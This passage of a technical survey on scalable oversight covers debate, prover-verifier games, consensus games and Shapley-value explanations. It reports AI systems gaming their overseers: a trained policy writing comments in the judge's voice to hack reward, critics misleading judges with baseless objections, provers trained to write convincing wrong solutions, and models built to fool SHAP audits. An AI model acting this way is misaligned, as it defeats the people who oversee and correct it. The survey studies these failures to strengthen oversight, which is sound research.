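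The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven, because most of the models already knew the answers and had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but changed it by less than 2 points for the other three large models. Following an instruction to believe something is different from believing it, so this version doesn't closely match the human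 experiment either.

Panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. Using different models mattered more than panel size. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't improve panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Copies of the same model tended to side with the majority whether or not it was right. In three-member panels that didn't have to reach a consensus, a judge that was the only one right switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time, and a judge that was the only one wrong switched 18% of the time. When the panel was made up of different models, the figures were 19% and 26%. For a panel of similar models, a vote without discussion is safer.

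### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They took each model's general ability from a public ranking and fitted separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in four games. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which an overseer with rating E₁ beats an opponent with rating E₂ with probability

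1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

On questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. This is encouraging because stronger judges improve oversight and stronger debaters don't undermine it. However, when the overseen model's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's, the estimated success rate was only 51.7% for debate. It was between 9% and 14% for the other games, such as finding flaws planted in code, and it fell further for stronger models.

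Part of debate's lead may come from its rules. Engels and colleagues based their debates on the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chooses between two answers and can succeed half the time by guessing. The estimates also depend on straight-line fits to results from models dating from 2025 or earlier.

One way to oversee a much stronger model is to work up to it in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three stages that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time.

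Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that a very weak judge performs close to chance when choosing between two opposed experts. In their alternative, two models that disagree look for the exact point in dispute, and either may adopt the other's answer. If they agree, the judge has little left to decide. On expert-level questions, judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth, and debate is meant for cases where a developer can't assume that.

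### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments only prompt models to debate. Irving and colleagues proposed training models on the judge's verdicts, which gives the models far more opportunity to learn what persuades the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to debate questions about stories the judge could not read. The model first learned from existing debate transcripts. It then debated copies of itself, and a variant of DPO made it more likely to produce speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters from before self-play. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

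With training, debaters nearly doubled how much they quoted from the stories, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' success carried over almost perfectly to an untrained GPT-4o judge, whereas the consultants had partly learned what appealed to one particular judge.

Arnesen and colleagues then separated the possible reasons for debate's advantage:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
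|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points come from hearing both sides and comparing them, and at most two come from the debaters' replies to each other. Single-round debates, which allow no replies, were just as accurate. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique is enough. It also means that these experiments hardly test the mechanism behind the theorems, in which debaters pursue a dispute through many rounds.

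Two projects in 2026 trained models to solve mathematics problems through debate. One model learned both to propose solutions and to criticise them, and a weaker model judged. Wells and colleagues found that the solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless objections. Both can happen together because correct solutions can still earn more reward on average, even if the critic attacks every solution.

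*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and stronger models. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means that the trained model learns to exploit the judge's errors. The policy came from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge assessed each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

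Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

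| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment. But debate training also used a learning rate four times lower and spent only about half of each batch on solutions, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

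The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Such limits keep the game balanced but leave little room to explain a subtle error. The critic still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and instructing it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference because attacking them earned more reward.

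The best debate format depended on the judge's strength. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to 50 words. Letting the proposer answer the critique made this weaker judge more reliable, and nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with a single critique. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

Researchers have not settled whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did no better with a frozen critic than with no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result with a method that imitates training but takes less compute. It generates multiple solutions and critiques and selects those that score best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score without a critic made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this,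 but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain. The experiment covered only 28 questions, and selecting among a few drafts puts less pressure on the judge than a long training run.

### A test before use

Elasky and colleagues suggest asking, before using debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. The other experiments add several comparisons, which a developer can run in this order.

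1. Collect tasks with known answers. They should resemble the intended use, and the model under supervision should write the solutions, so that the errors are realistic. About 400 tasks are enough to detect a gain of seven points. If debate changes a fifth of the verdicts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points.

2. Measure the judge without a critic. Record its verdicts when it sees only the answer and again after consultancy, and use the better result as the baseline. Count wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected separately. With human judges, have some people answer twice without seeing a debate, to show how much accuracy changes by itself.

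3. Measure the critic alone. Have it label each answer as correct or incorrect before it argues. If it does no better than the judge, debate is unlikely to help, and a stronger critic or one from a different developer is the next thing to try.

4. Add one critique, then a full exchange. Keep the longer format only if it improves the verdicts, which is most likely with a weak judge.

5. Check what happens when the critic is wrong. Split the results by whether the critic was right, and include some deliberately false critiques. Suppose the critic is right in a share c of cases, and the judge is right 88% of the time when the critic is right and 47% when it is wrong. The judge's overall accuracy is then

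   0.88 × c + 0.47 × (1 − c)

A judge that is 80% accurate on its own gains from the debate only if c is above about 80%. With c at 90%, the judge's accuracy rises to 84%, but using the critic's own label would give 90%. The debate then adds nothing to the critic's label, and the judge offers little protection against a dishonest critic.

6. Put the judge under pressure if its verdicts will be used for training. Generate many solutions to each task, select those that the judge scores highest, and see whether they are more accurate than the rest. Repeat this with critiques selected to lower the score. If the judge's scores rise while accuracy falls, training would probably make the problem worse. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on a version with 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Leaving out the rebuttals removes about 95% of the calls to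 the debating model.

7. Keep testing during training. Set aside tasks with known answers and track the judge's accuracy on them, along with the length of the critiques. A rising reward with falling accuracy is a reason to stop.

None of these experiments trained models on tasks without a checkable answer, such as judging a research plan. For such tasks, experts have to establish the known answers by examining a sample in depth, and good results on mathematics or code cannot replace that work.

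## Games between a model that answers and a model that checks

In a prover-verifier game, one model, the prover, argues for an answer, and a usually weaker model, the verifier, learns to decide whether to accept it. Unlike debate, the game has no opponent to find flaws in the argument. Designers hope the prover will learn to write arguments that both people and the verifier can check easily.

### Completeness, soundness and the order of moves

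*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. Their interests therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a correct "yes" answer, and sound if no prover can convince it of an incorrect one. A valid proof system needs both properties, because a verifier could achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything.

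Whether an equilibrium has them depends on when the players commit to their strategies and when they see the problem. Anil and colleagues compare eight possible orders:

| Order | Is every equilibrium a valid proof system? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem (two orders) | Yes | – |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
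| Prover commits, then the verifier, then they see the problem | No | The prover reveals nothing |
| Verifier sees the problem before committing (four orders) | No | The verifier needs no proof |

In the last row, the verifier's best strategy for its single problem is always to answer yes or always to answer no, whichever is correct. In the theory, it can choose the correct answer, so the prover's message doesn't matter.

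A prover that commits first has a reason to send uninformative messages, because they minimize its loss. That loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half the problems. If the messages carry no information, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give 90% on half the problems and 10% on the rest, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20.

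When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a valid proof system is an equilibrium, but so is a pair of strategies in which the prover sends no proofs and the verifier ignores every message. The prover has no reason to send proofs that will be ignored, so the verifier has no reason to start reading. Letting the verifier commit first removes this second equilibrium, because the verifier can then commit to a complete and sound rule. The prover's best response is to supply a valid proof whenever one exists, and the verifier makes no mistakes. This result assumes that such a rule is among the verifier's options.

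In their experiments, Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn to search for a Nash equilibrium. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further, to test whether the verifier's rule would also work if the verifier moved first. In one task, the verifier had to name the colour of a small plus sign hidden in an image. It could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. The prover learned to send the position of the plus when the plus had the right colour, and otherwise the position of the most similar-looking patch, which the verifier rejected.

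The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim once the prover became adversarial. (The paper's tables list this as zero precision, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts every true claim. The captions also call the measure specificity, which fits.) High accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because that accuracy may depend on the prover's cooperation.

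### Training a prover against a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the game to written solutions of school mathematics problems. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. One prover model played two roles under different instructions: a helpful prover that should solve the problem, and a misleading one that should reach a wrong answer convincingly. Each round has two stages:

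1. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, in equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. Train a fresh prover against this verifier with PPO and a small KL penalty, giving it either role at random.

Misleading solutions that fooled one verifier become training examples for the next, so the prover has to find new tricks. The prover's reward depends on its role, on whether the answer is right, and on how the verifier's score compares with the average for that problem. For a solution that scores 0.5 above average, and for any that scores below average, the rewards are:

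| Role and score | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, 0.5 above average | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Misleading, 0.5 above average | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either role, below average | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a game with the verifier as leader has an equilibrium exactly when a complete and sound proof system exists. The proof requires that a solution fitting the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. The rewards in the table don't meet this requirement, because a helpful prover loses less for a convincing wrong solution (−0.5) than for an unconvincing right one (−1). A reward closer to what the theorem requires worked worse. With that reward, the two roles quickly drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart by style without learning to check the mathematics.

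In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues measured the effect on people by giving 75 raters 45 seconds to judge each solution. They collected nearly 16,000 judgements and compared the game with training that rewarded only correct answers. Under that training, solutions grew longer, solved the same question several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Raters made almost twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

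With the game, raters became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. But the model's own accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, to roughly 60% instead of 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Leading models now solve far harder mathematics, so these figures are useful mainly as a record of the trade-off.

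The misleading prover's errors also became subtler. One problem states that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early misleading solution multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. A later one did its arithmetic correctly but multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, and got 75 instead of 45. Raters caught fewer of the later errors, but the ten people in this pilot saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

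Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions became hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they didn't tune the settings for every verifier size.

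The method needs a known answer to every training problem, and the experiment covered only one fairly easy dataset. The comparison may also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by training for readability, because the prover had to reason and explain in the same text. In addition, stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given a less accurate but more readable model to compare against.

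### Leaving the solver alone

One model can be trained to find answers and another to explain them. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. They then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. When the translator's role is to mislead the verifier, it also receives the correct answer so that it can argue for a different one without solving the problem.

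For completeness, Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when the solver is right, whereas the game of Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right on every problem. Kim and Lee prove that, with the verifier as leader, the translator and verifier are in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound.

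They used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, and tested on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, in a version of the earlier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The gap to the last row is less informative because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score.

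Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so it remains open whether the translations are easier to check. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better organised, and that the misleading translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing errors. The verifier was much closer in size to the translator than it was in the earlier experiment, and using an even smaller verifier brought little visible improvement in readability.

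Human tests matter here because the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and in those cases the translator writes a tidy argument for a wrong answer. The training reward does little to prevent this. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores above average loses an amount equal to its standardised score, which cannot exceed 1.73 with four translations per problem. One that scores below average loses 2. The below-average translation therefore always receives a lower reward than the above-average one, even though a less convincing argument is more likely to alert a reader to the error.

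A translation also gives reasons to believe an answer, but the solver may have reached the answer in a different way. The translation therefore does not help someone who wants to know how the solver works.

### When the checker is a person

In these games the verifier reads a single message and can't ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) reports that this protocol has important theoretical limitations. A person who reviews an answer can ask for details, but can also misread them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what such a review can guarantee. The model may use any strategy, and the person makes a limited number of checks. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

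Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This allows for the worst case, in which every botched check passes. The person accepts once the product of these bounds falls to δ, the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim. A true claim passes n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ, where a is the lowest chance that the model answers a question adequately.

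Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time and δ is 5%. A perfect checker needs five checks. A checker who performs each check correctly 90% of the time needs six, because q̄ rises to 0.55. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim then falls to 0.9⁶, or 53%. Adding checks reduces false acceptances but makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected.

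The checks must also have a known chance of exposing an error. In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser tests requirements drawn at random from a list of 100. A schedule with one conflict passes a correct check 99% of the time. With c at 90% and δ at 5%, the organiser would need 332 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule would be practically zero. The organiser may find a conflict sooner by asking about suspicious entries, but can count those questions towards acceptance only if they can also justify a bound on the chance that such questions expose an error.

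Splitting a review into small checks can still help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a proposed matrix product with the same total effort, which are doing the full multiplication and running five quick randomised tests. They assume a person does the full calculation correctly 93.8% of the time, so the upper bound on the chance of accepting a false result is 6.2%, above the 5% target. With the five tests, that bound is 3.3%, and a correct result passes at least 91% of the time. If the full calculation were half as mentally demanding as they assume, it would also meet the targets for both rejecting false results and accepting correct ones.

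These guarantees depend on c holding against every strategy the model might use, including presenting true answers in a confusing way. An average success rate among volunteers doesn't establish that. Zhang and colleagues tested models rather than people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers and the smaller Haiku 4.5 checked them, without prescribed checks or an evidence threshold. On science questions from GPQA, 94% of the answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right, compared with 51% of the rest. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and 25% of the right ones. A checker that can't follow the material may provide no protection, even if it asks questions.

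### Making one model agree with itself

A language model can both propose an answer and judge one, and the two modes often disagree. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) look for an equilibrium between them without training the model. A coin toss determines whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list, and the discriminator, which sees the answer but not the result of the toss, guesses which kind was required. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

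As with raters paid for agreement, a high score doesn't guarantee truth. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the players also score perfectly if the generator says "Nairobi" for correct and "Honolulu" for incorrect and the discriminator reads the answers that way. Jacob and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty towards each player's starting policy, which comes from the model's own probabilities. Let v be the coin's result, y an answer, and Q_t(y, v) half the average probability that the discriminator has given to v on seeing y in the first t rounds. The generator's update is

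π_{t+1}(y given v) ∝ exp([Q_t(y, v) + λ log π₁(y given v)] / [1/(ηt) + λ])

where π₁ is its starting policy, λ the strength of the penalty and η the learning rate. The discriminator's update has the same form with the roles reversed.

Suppose the generator starts with 45% on Honolulu and 55% on Nairobi when told to be correct, and the reverse when told to be incorrect. The discriminator starts with an 80% chance of calling Honolulu correct and a 20% chance for Nairobi. Jacob and colleagues set λ and η to 0.1. The first update moves both players close to even odds on Honolulu, with the generator at 50.7% and the discriminator at 50.2%, because the term 1/(ηt) is large at the start. As this term shrinks, the payoffs and starting policies gain influence. After 100 updates the generator is a little above 60% and the discriminator a little above 70%, and after 5,000 both are at about 99%.

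The discriminator's stronger preference decides the outcome here. If it had favoured Nairobi just as strongly, the players would have settled on the wrong city. The game can resolve a disagreement within the model, but it adds no new information about the world.

The final policies then rank the candidate answers. The original tests used LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023:

| Test | Generator's usual ranking | Discriminator alone | Contrast between prompts | Consensus game |
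|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.4% | 40.4% | 30.5% | 39.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 68.2% | 52.5% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.3% | 42.7% | 56.5% | 58.3% |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 46.4% | 46.0% | 53.1% | 56.4% |

On ARC-Challenge, the small model with the game scored higher than LLaMA-65B's published 56.0%. Most of the small model's 11-point improvement comes from the generator's starting policy, which compares how likely an answer is when the prompt requests a correct answer and when it requests an incorrect one. That policy alone, shown in the fourth column, accounts for 9.2 points, and the game adds the other 1.8.

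The game also doesn't always help. On school mathematics it scored 15.1%, compared with 14.7% for a majority vote over the same samples, a difference within the variation between runs. With the 13B model, it scored 61.1% on questions about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, while the discriminator alone scored 69.2%. Changing the penalty strengths raised the game's score to 70.6%, so the result depends on tuning. The game adds little computing time, since 5,000 updates take about a fifth of a second.

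Sun and colleagues describe a later analysis, from 2025, that uses a different game to study decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. In this game, the decoding rule moves first and an adversary follows. The solution helps explain why common sampling rules work well, but the analysis doesn't test whether the consensus game makes answers more accurate.

### Selecting the words that justify a prediction

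Cooperation carries a similar risk when the aim is to explain a prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits a classifier into a selector, which picks words from a text, and a predictor, which receives only those words. The selected words serve as the explanation. This makes the explanation part of the model, unlike methods that divide credit for a finished model's output among its inputs.

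Lei and colleagues trained the two networks together to minimise

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks

A break is a switch between selected and unselected words, so the last term favours selecting whole phrases. The training data has no labels showing which words to select. The selector samples a few selections for each text, and training makes those with a low loss more likely.

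The test used 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked which sentences concerned which quality. The selector picked 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, and 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. For an attention model, which learns a weight for each word, the figure was 81%. For the palate rating, the selector's figure was 80%.

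These results suggest that the selector usually chose meaningful words, but the objective doesn't require it to. The selector reads the whole review, so it could work out the rating itself and pass it on in code, for instance by selecting a comma for a good beer and the word "the" for a bad one. The predictor would learn the code and be right every time. The penalty for selecting a six-word phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" is 5λ₁ higher than for a single comma. If both lead to the same prediction, the code scores better on the objective, even though a reader learns nothing from the selected word.

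One remedy is to train the networks separately, which gives them less opportunity to develop a code together. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes such a method as a way round the difficulty of training both at once. Another remedy is to add an opponent. Anil and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Chang and colleagues in which some selectors support the true label and others support a false one, while a discriminator tries to tell them apart.

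Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which Wäldchen and colleagues introduced for images in 2024, turn this into a measurable guarantee. Arthur is the predictor and may decline to answer. Merlin selects features that help Arthur classify correctly, and a third player, Morgana, selects features that mislead him. The comma code fails against Morgana because bad reviews contain commas too, so she can select one and make Arthur call the beer good. To avoid being misled, Arthur has to rely on features that rarely occur in the wrong class.

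The simplest case shows how this yields a bound. Suppose good and bad reviews are equally common and Merlin always uses the same phrase to signal a good one. If Arthur recognises 95% of good reviews this way, at least 95% of good reviews contain the phrase. If Morgana can fool him on only 5% of bad reviews, at most 5% of bad reviews contain it. So at least 95% of the reviews with the phrase are good.

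With many phrases, an explanation can be weak even when the error rates are the same. Suppose there are 100 phrases, each good review contains exactly one of them, and each phrase appears in 1% of good reviews. If 5% of bad reviews contain all 100, Morgana still succeeds only 5% of the time, but each phrase appears in at least 5% of bad reviews and only 1% of good ones. The theorem by Wäldchen and colleagues therefore includes asymmetric feature correlation, a measure of how strongly features cluster in one class. The theorem also depends on how well Morgana searches compared with Merlin, because a meaningless code can look safe if Morgana searches poorly.

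## Explaining an output by dividing credit among its inputs

A developer can calculate Shapley values for a finished model without retraining it or looking inside it, whereas Merlin-Arthur classifiers learn their explanations during training. The model's inputs are the players in a cooperative game, and a coalition's value is the model's output when only the inputs in that coalition are present. The players can be words, sentences, retrieved passages or image patches. They can also be parts of the model, such as layers or attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text.

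### The formula and its axioms

Suppose a classifier reads the words "not good film" and gives the probability that the review is positive.

| Words present | Probability of a positive verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.1 |

Adding "film" changes none of these numbers. With v(S) for the value of a coalition S and n for the number of players, the Shapley value of player i is

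φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. "Not" lowers the probability by 0.1 in the half of all orders where it joins before "good" and by 0.8 in the other half, so its Shapley value is −0.45. "Good" raises the probability by 0.4 when it joins before "not" and lowers it by 0.3 when it joins later, so its Shapley value is 0.05. "Film" gets 0.

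No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of all the players together minus the value of none. Here −0.45 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.1 − 0.5.
- Symmetry: two players that always contribute the same amount get the same score.
- Null player: a player that never changes the value gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two games, each player's score is the sum of its scores in the two games.

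Shapley's original theory sets the value of the empty coalition to zero. A language model still responds to an empty prompt, so *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses that response as the baseline.

### How an interaction disappears

A score of 0.05 makes "good" look almost irrelevant, although the word moves the probability by at least 0.3 whenever it joins. The two effects nearly cancel because "good" means something different after "not". The interaction between the two words is

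v(both) − v("not") − v("good") + v(none) = 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7

The Shapley value splits this equally. "Good" gets its separate effect of 0.4 minus 0.35, or 0.05, and "not" gets −0.1 minus 0.35, or −0.45. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to "never" and "fails", but they don't show the double negative that explains those scores.

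Interaction indices report such joint effects separately. For a pair of words in a longer text, an index calculates the expression above with different sets of other words present, then averages the results. The expression for a larger group has more terms, with alternating signs. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, so a method can't examine every group.

### Reducing the number of model calls

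Even the ordinary Shapley value requires the output for every coalition of words. A text of n words has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 words and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

Sampling is the simplest remedy. A program draws a random order, adds the words one at a time and records each change in the output. Each word's average change approaches its Shapley value as more orders are sampled. KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, fits an additive model to sampled coalitions by weighted regression. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, the weights favour very small and very large coalitions, where one player's effect is easiest to see.

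*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) always includes the coalitions that leave out a single word and adds random ones. A word's score is the average value of the coalitions that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. This is closer to the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight, than to the Shapley value that the method is named after. If an answer requires all three passages in a prompt, each passage has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding random coalitions improved on the leave-one-out set only when they sampled at least 40% of all coalitions, which would be about 430 million for a prompt of 30 words.

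*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) uses the structure of long documents to save time. It scores whole passages first, then the sentences in the important passages, and then the words in the important sentences. It also checks whether the model would repeat an answer it has already given to a similar coalition, which is faster than generating the answer again. Word-level scores for ten documents had taken 12 to 20 hours per question on one GPU, and these changes cut that to about an hour or less. However, a passage that matters only together with another one may score too low for its sentences to be scored.

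SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, searches for interactions directly. It relies on the observation that a small number of interactions usually account for most of a model's output. The method writes the value as a sum of terms, one for each group of words, whose signs depend on whether an even or odd number of the group's words are present. For the example, the sum is

0.475 ± 0.225 ± 0.025 ± 0.175

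The last three terms are for "not", "good" and the pair. In a long text, most terms are close to zero, so SPEX can recover the large ones without testing every coalition. It chooses which coalitions to test using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, but needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of trees to imitate the model's outputs and reads the interactions off the trees. It works less well when interactions aren't nested.

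*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which calculates the trees' interactions exactly and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an interaction version of KernelSHAP. The correction can add more noise than it removes, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players. In larger games with n players and interactions of up to k players, the number of sampled coalitions should be far above n^(k−1), which is 10,000 for 100 players and groups of three. These tests measure how closely an estimate matches the exact index, not whether the index answers the user's question.

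### Choices that change the answer

The game has to be defined before anyone can solve it, and several reasonable definitions give "good" different scores, sometimes with the opposite sign.

| Version of the calculation | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, absent words deleted | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds of the probability | −2.40 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −1.21 | −0.40 |
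| Plausible words in place of absent ones | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| A second word that duplicates "good" | −0.57 | 0.08 for each copy |
| Sliding window of two words | −0.45 | −0.125 |
| Removing one word from the full text | −0.80 | −0.30 |

The logarithm magnifies changes at low probabilities, so the fall from 0.4 to 0.1 outweighs the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and "good" gets a negative score.

The fourth row concerns how to remove a word. Horovicz and Goldshmidt delete it, Kang and colleagues replace it with a mask symbol, and other methods insert a plausible alternative. Deleting "good" leaves "not film", which few reviews contain. Inserting an alternative might produce "not bad film" or "not boring film". If these replacements raise the average probability for "not" alone from 0.4 to 0.6, the score of "good" becomes negative.

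*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes the choice of how to fill the gaps as a catch-22. Filling them without regard to the remaining inputs creates examples unlike any in the training data, so the scores depend on how the model handles unrealistic cases. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP uses. Filling the gaps with values that fit the remaining inputs avoids unrealistic cases but requires a model of how the inputs are related. It can also give credit to an input that the model ignores, if that input helps to predict one that the model uses.

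The row with a duplicate comes from another of their objections. If a second word carries the same information as "good", so that either word alone has the same effect as both together, the score for "not" drops from −0.45 to −0.57. "Good" and its copy together score 0.17, more than three times what "good" scored without the copy, although the classifier's output is the same.

To save time, Naudot and colleagues propose a sliding-window version that removes only neighbouring words and leaves the rest of the text in place. With 20 words and a window of three, it needs at most 144 calls. But "not" is always present when the window covers "good film", so "good" gets too much of the negative effect of "not", and the scores no longer add up to −0.4.

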